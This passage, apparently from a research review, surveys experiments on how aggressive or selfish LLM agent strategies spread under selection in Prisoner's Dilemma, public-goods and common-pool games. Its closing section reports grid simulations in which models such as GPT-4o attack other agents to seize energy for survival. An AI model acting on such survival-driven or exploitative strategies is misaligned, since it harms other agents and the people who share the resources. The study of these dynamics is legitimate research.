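| | Story | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| | Self-critique | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
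| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| | Story | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| | Self-critique | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Direct | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| | Story | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| | Self-critique | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance in every row, even when it started with two thirds of the population.

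Claude Sonnet 4.6's direct strategies illustrate why. Two of its cooperative agents earned 2.98 points each per round, while two aggressive agents earned 1.00 each. When an aggressive agent met a cooperative one, both earned 1.89, so the aggressor earned less than it would have by cooperating and no more than its opponent. At these payoffs, an aggressive agent averages 1.64 points and a cooperative one 2.59 in a population with equal numbers of each type. With eight aggressors, the averages are 1.32 and 2.19, so the few cooperative agents still earn more and spread.

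ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies in the 2025 experiment outscored their opponents. Against a cooperative agent, they earned 2.09 and their opponent earned 1.55, while two cooperative agents earned 3.00 each. Aggression therefore lowered the aggressor's score by 0.91 and its opponent's by 1.45, which is spite in the biological sense. A lone aggressor would be ahead only in a population of two. Among 11 cooperative agents, it would fall behind because the others would average 2.87.

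Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable to aggression when it worked from a story. When cooperative and aggressive agents met, the cooperative ones earned 0.99 and the aggressive ones 1.80. Two aggressive agents earned 1.29 each. Cooperative agents do better when the two types are equal in number (1.82 against 1.57), but aggressive agents do better once there are eight of them (1.43 against 1.33). The tipping point resembles the one in the first-strike model, although here the victims could respond, but did so badly. The effect of the story format matters for the port because a trader is more likely to describe a business situation to a delegate than to give it a payoff table.

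### What self-critique changed

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made aggression more successful in all four models. In runs that started from equal numbers and had no errors, the rate of aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 14% to 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2% to 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The main reason is that the rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated more. With the direct prompt, the cooperation rate of Claude's cooperative strategies was 56 percentage points higher than that of its aggressive ones. After self-critique, the gap was 16 points. Two aggressive agents playing each other then earned 2.43 each instead of 1.00, and an aggressive agent earned 2.82 against a cooperative one. In a population with equal numbers of each type, aggressive agents averaged 2.66 and cooperative ones 2.89.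 Selection still worked against aggression, but the difference was small enough for chance to decide many of the runs.

Willis and colleagues had found the same effect in 2025, and both they and Zúñiga Bolívar warn that techniques for improving strategies could make aggression more viable. But Claude's aggressive strategies became competitive by becoming milder. A takeover by either the milder or the original versions would count as a victory for aggression, but each agent would score 2.43 points per round under the milder versions and 1.00 under the originals, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

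Some models' aggressive agents stayed aggressive after self-critique. GPT-5.4 Mini's still earned only 1.07 each when paired with each other, but they seldom won. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more worrying because its revised aggressive agents took over the population ten times as often as before and still earned only 1.49 each when paired with each other.

### When agents make mistakes

Errors favored aggressive agents with every model and every prompt. In populations that started with equal numbers of each type of agent, errors raised the average rate of aggressive takeovers from 13% to 29%. The error rate was high, with at least one of the two moves wrong in 19% of rounds.

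Mistakes start feuds between agents that retaliate, and these can greatly reduce payoffs, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies. With the direct prompt, two of its cooperative agents each earned 2.99 per round without errors and 2.07 with them. Two aggressive agents dropped only from 1.56 to 1.51, because they had little cooperation to lose. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also hide aggression. Without errors, a player that breaks a run of cooperation must be trying to exploit its opponent, but with errors it may have done so by accident, so the opponent has less reason to retaliate.

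Even so, errors mostly removed aggression's disadvantage without giving it a clear advantage. When populations of the newer models started with an aggressive majority and made errors, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Aggression took over more often than chance in only three of the twelve combinations, all of them with Gemini models.

### Selfishness in large groups

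The 2026 simulation of 512 users by Willis and colleagues gave much worse results. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and had each write programs with a selfish or a collective attitude for three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which doubles and is then divided equally.
- In the collective risk game, each player keeps one unit or gives it up, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives.
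- In the common pool game, each player harvests lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. If everybody harvests heavily in the first round, nothing is left.

Each game lasted 20 rounds. Players learned how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. Willis and colleagues had in mind assistants sharing an online service that slows down when they overuse it. They point out that AI crawlers collecting training data have already taken some small code-hosting sites offline.

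The table gives the share of users whose assistants had a collective attitude at the end.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% |

Selection could also favour the model that was worst for the group. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, mainly because many cooperated in the first round. Groups of only GPT's selfish strategies did almost as badly as possible. Yet in groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies spread to 65% of the population, and Gemini's to 16%.

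### Why the two sets of results conflict

The models are unlikely to be the main reason the results differed, because GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both experiments. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its aggressive strategies, starting from equal numbers, took over in only 2% to 12% of error-free runs. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies came to dominate the public goods and collective risk games. The instructions also differed, since "selfish" doesn't mean the same as "aggressive", but the games differed far more.

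Group size clearly matters. Willis and colleagues changed it while keeping the models and the imitation rule the same. In the public goods game, a player that contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.50 to 0.97.

Retaliation also gets weaker as groups grow. A player that stops contributing lowers every other member's payoff by half a unit in a group of four, but by only 0.03 in a group of 64. This hurts members who contributed as much as those who didn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that answers a defector by defecting cuts that opponent's payoff from 5 to 1 and harms nobody else.

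Playing in groups instead of pairs probably had its own effect. Even in groups of four, selfish users were the majority in two of the three games. Players could not retaliate against only the player that deserved it, and they had 20 rounds to benefit from a good relationship, compared with 1,000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis and colleagues did not vary anonymity or the number of rounds, so their separate effects are unknown.

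They also suggest that small groups did better because some groups of four, by chance, consist entirely of collective assistants and may earn so much that others copy their members. But this luck should average out when each assistant plays more games, and raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results. It may matter more that the strategies respond to what others do. One more collective assistant can often tip a group of four into cooperating, but it rarely makes a difference in a group of 64.

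The copying rule is a less promising explanation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, an agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its payoff. In the group games, each user compared results with one other user and was more likely to imitate a better earner. Both rules spread whatever earns more, so switching between them should mainly change how much luck matters. In groups of 64, selfish users were the majority whether Willis and colleagues made imitation a quarter as sensitive to payoffs or four times as sensitive. Collective users made up 23% to 36% of the population in the first case and 3% to 6% in the second.

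Population size can't explain the conflict either. Agents in small populations benefit from harming their rivals, so the population of 12 should have been the more aggressive one.

### Group size and population size

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the population size while keeping the group size fixed. In each group, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, there is a known probability that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units. A player's fair share is 2 units per round. Unlike in the games of Willis and colleagues, the players can see what each of the others has contributed, and the models choose every move themselves instead of writing a program in advance.

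Huynh and colleagues had five models play one another in different combinations, then used the measured payoffs to calculate which models would spread. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. It usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. This often made the group miss the target, but a player that contributes less than its partners always keeps more than they do on average, unless the catastrophe is certain. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups of models chosen by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

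When the population grew to 30 and players were still drawn into groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its exact share almost every time. This change appeared once the population reached only seven or eight agents. In a population larger than one group, an agent that makes its own group fail still beats its partners, but it also competes with members of groups that succeeded.

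So a larger population can favour restraint, even though having more agents in each interaction undermines it. The 5,000 delegates at a port could be peaceful if they met in pairs and still overuse a booking system they all share.

The calculation assumed much stronger selection than Willis and colleagues used in their group games. Under its copying rule, an agent has a 95% chance of copying another that earns 3 units more, but in the 512-user simulation the chance of copying never exceeded about 73%. Huynh and colleagues found that the winners changed when selection was weak or when they removed one of the models.

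The restraint of these models was mostly a habit. Four of the five contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could not help anyone. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing in the zero-risk games. A principal could change such a habit with one line in a prompt, and selection could then spread the altered version.

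Huynh and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others in which selection acted on the prompts. The prompts came to favor defection when individuals competed, but continued to favor cooperation when whole groups competed.

### Differences between developers' models

In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment with the four newer models, aggression took over most often with Google's two models, in 42% to 43% of runs across all conditions, and least often with GPT-5.4 Mini, in 30%. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had found the same contrast between Google's and OpenAI's models. That study ran tournaments that varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and it collected 32,000 written explanations from the models. Because the two designs differ, their agreement makes it less likely that the contrast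 came from one set of prompts.

But the contrast between the companies is not stable. With the direct prompt, equal numbers and no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini both had an aggressive takeover rate of 2%, while Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 14%. Rankings also change between model generations and games. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran ten generations of a game in which players can give something up to benefit others. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with OpenAI's GPT-4o. New agents received advice from the survivors before writing their own strategies, so the trends may reflect how each model rewrites advice rather than which strategies earned the most.

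Coding ability may also have affected the comparison between companies. In the experiment with the four newer models, each company's own model turned its strategies into programs, so a poor translation could look like a difference in disposition. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, avoided this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini turn all the strategies from four Chinese models into programs.

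| Model | Equal numbers | Equal numbers, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

With the direct prompt, aggression took over in an average of 5% of the Chinese models' runs that started from equal numbers without errors, the same as for the four Western models. DeepSeek and GLM produced significantly more takeovers than Qwen and Kimi, so the company mattered more than the country. Across all three prompts, aggression took over in 1% to 23% of runs that started from equal numbers without errors, 25% to 44% with errors, and 55% to 80% with errors and an aggressive majority.

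Errors changed the results most for Qwen3-Max. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated, so they were the least successful of all in games without errors. In games with errors, they won 44% of runs that started with equal numbers, well above the 33% expected by chance. Someone who tested the model only in error-free games would therefore have picked the wrong model for a market with many misunderstandings.

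To check the translation, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate a tenth of the strategies. The rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most four percentage points, but a large shift was unlikely because nine tenths of the programs were unchanged.

Each of these Prisoner's Dilemma populations contained strategies from only one model, so the results show how aggression fares among Kimi agents or among GLM agents, but not which model would win if traders could choose between them.

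### Units and labels

Choices that look trivial can change the behaviour that selection acts on. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory this changes nothing, just as it makes no difference whether money is counted in pounds or pence. They ran 10,000 games with five models in five languages.

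| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen cooperated slightly less with larger numbers. Changing the units could therefore change how an experiment ranks models by cooperativeness.

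Labels were no more reliable. Each agent's prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when told they were selfish, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. Han and colleagues don't establish why. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" may have suggested helping the police, but that is a guess. This problem is less likely in the experiments where models wrote programs, because the researchers checked that aggressive programs cooperated less.

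Han and colleagues calculated how four textbook strategies, including tit for tat and constant defection, would spread if agents compared payoffs in pairs and copied the better earner. They did not put the language models themselves under selection. Larger payoffs widened the gaps between agents and made copying more sensitive to success, so constant defection became more common. At the largest scales it took over almost completely. The scale of the payoffs would not matter under the selection rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves each agent's share of the total unchanged.

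### Agents that can attack one another

The biggest difference between these games and the port is that no player in the games can disable another. A defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes away part of the victim's payoff for one round, and the victim can respond in the next. In the first-strike model, this means s is zero and the relationship is very long, which is about as favourable to conditional restraint as a game can be.

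A small change to the rules, which is an illustration and not part of any of the experiments, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an opening defection disables the opponent for the rest of the match with probability s, so that the attacker earns 5 points in each of the 1,000 rounds. If it fails, both players defect from then on and earn about 1 point a round. Two players that cooperate throughout earn 3,000 points each. Attacking then pays on average if

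5,000s + 1,000(1 − s) > 3,000

that is, if s is above one half. Agents that were certain to retaliate if they could would no longer deter such an attack.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack other agents and take their energy. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but gave the agents no goal.

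In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy left and none to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. Three other OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per model, and small differences mean little.

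Claude models do attack each other under some rules. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents into a similar world, where attacks did damage in proportion to the attacker's strength. In two runs with fairly mild scarcity, the agents made 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four survived. Greater scarcity led to fewer attacks, because agents starved sooner.

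In a single run where agents could also reproduce, there were no attacks. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition over reproduction replacing the threat of death. But that run also used a smaller grid, lasted 40 turns instead of 60 and let agents message one another, so any of these differences could have contributed.

Neither simulation let successful agents pass on their dispositions. Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents identical prompts, so an attacker's offspring had no greater tendency to attack than any other agent's. Pasichnyk's agents passed on strength, speed and other physical attributes, but they all used the same model to make decisions. In both simulations, agents that survived by attacking could leave more descendants without making attacks more common. A test of selection for first strikes would need agents that have different instructions and pass them on to their offspring.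 Pilgrim and colleagues built a market for arithmetic answers with such agents, but the agents could not attack each other.
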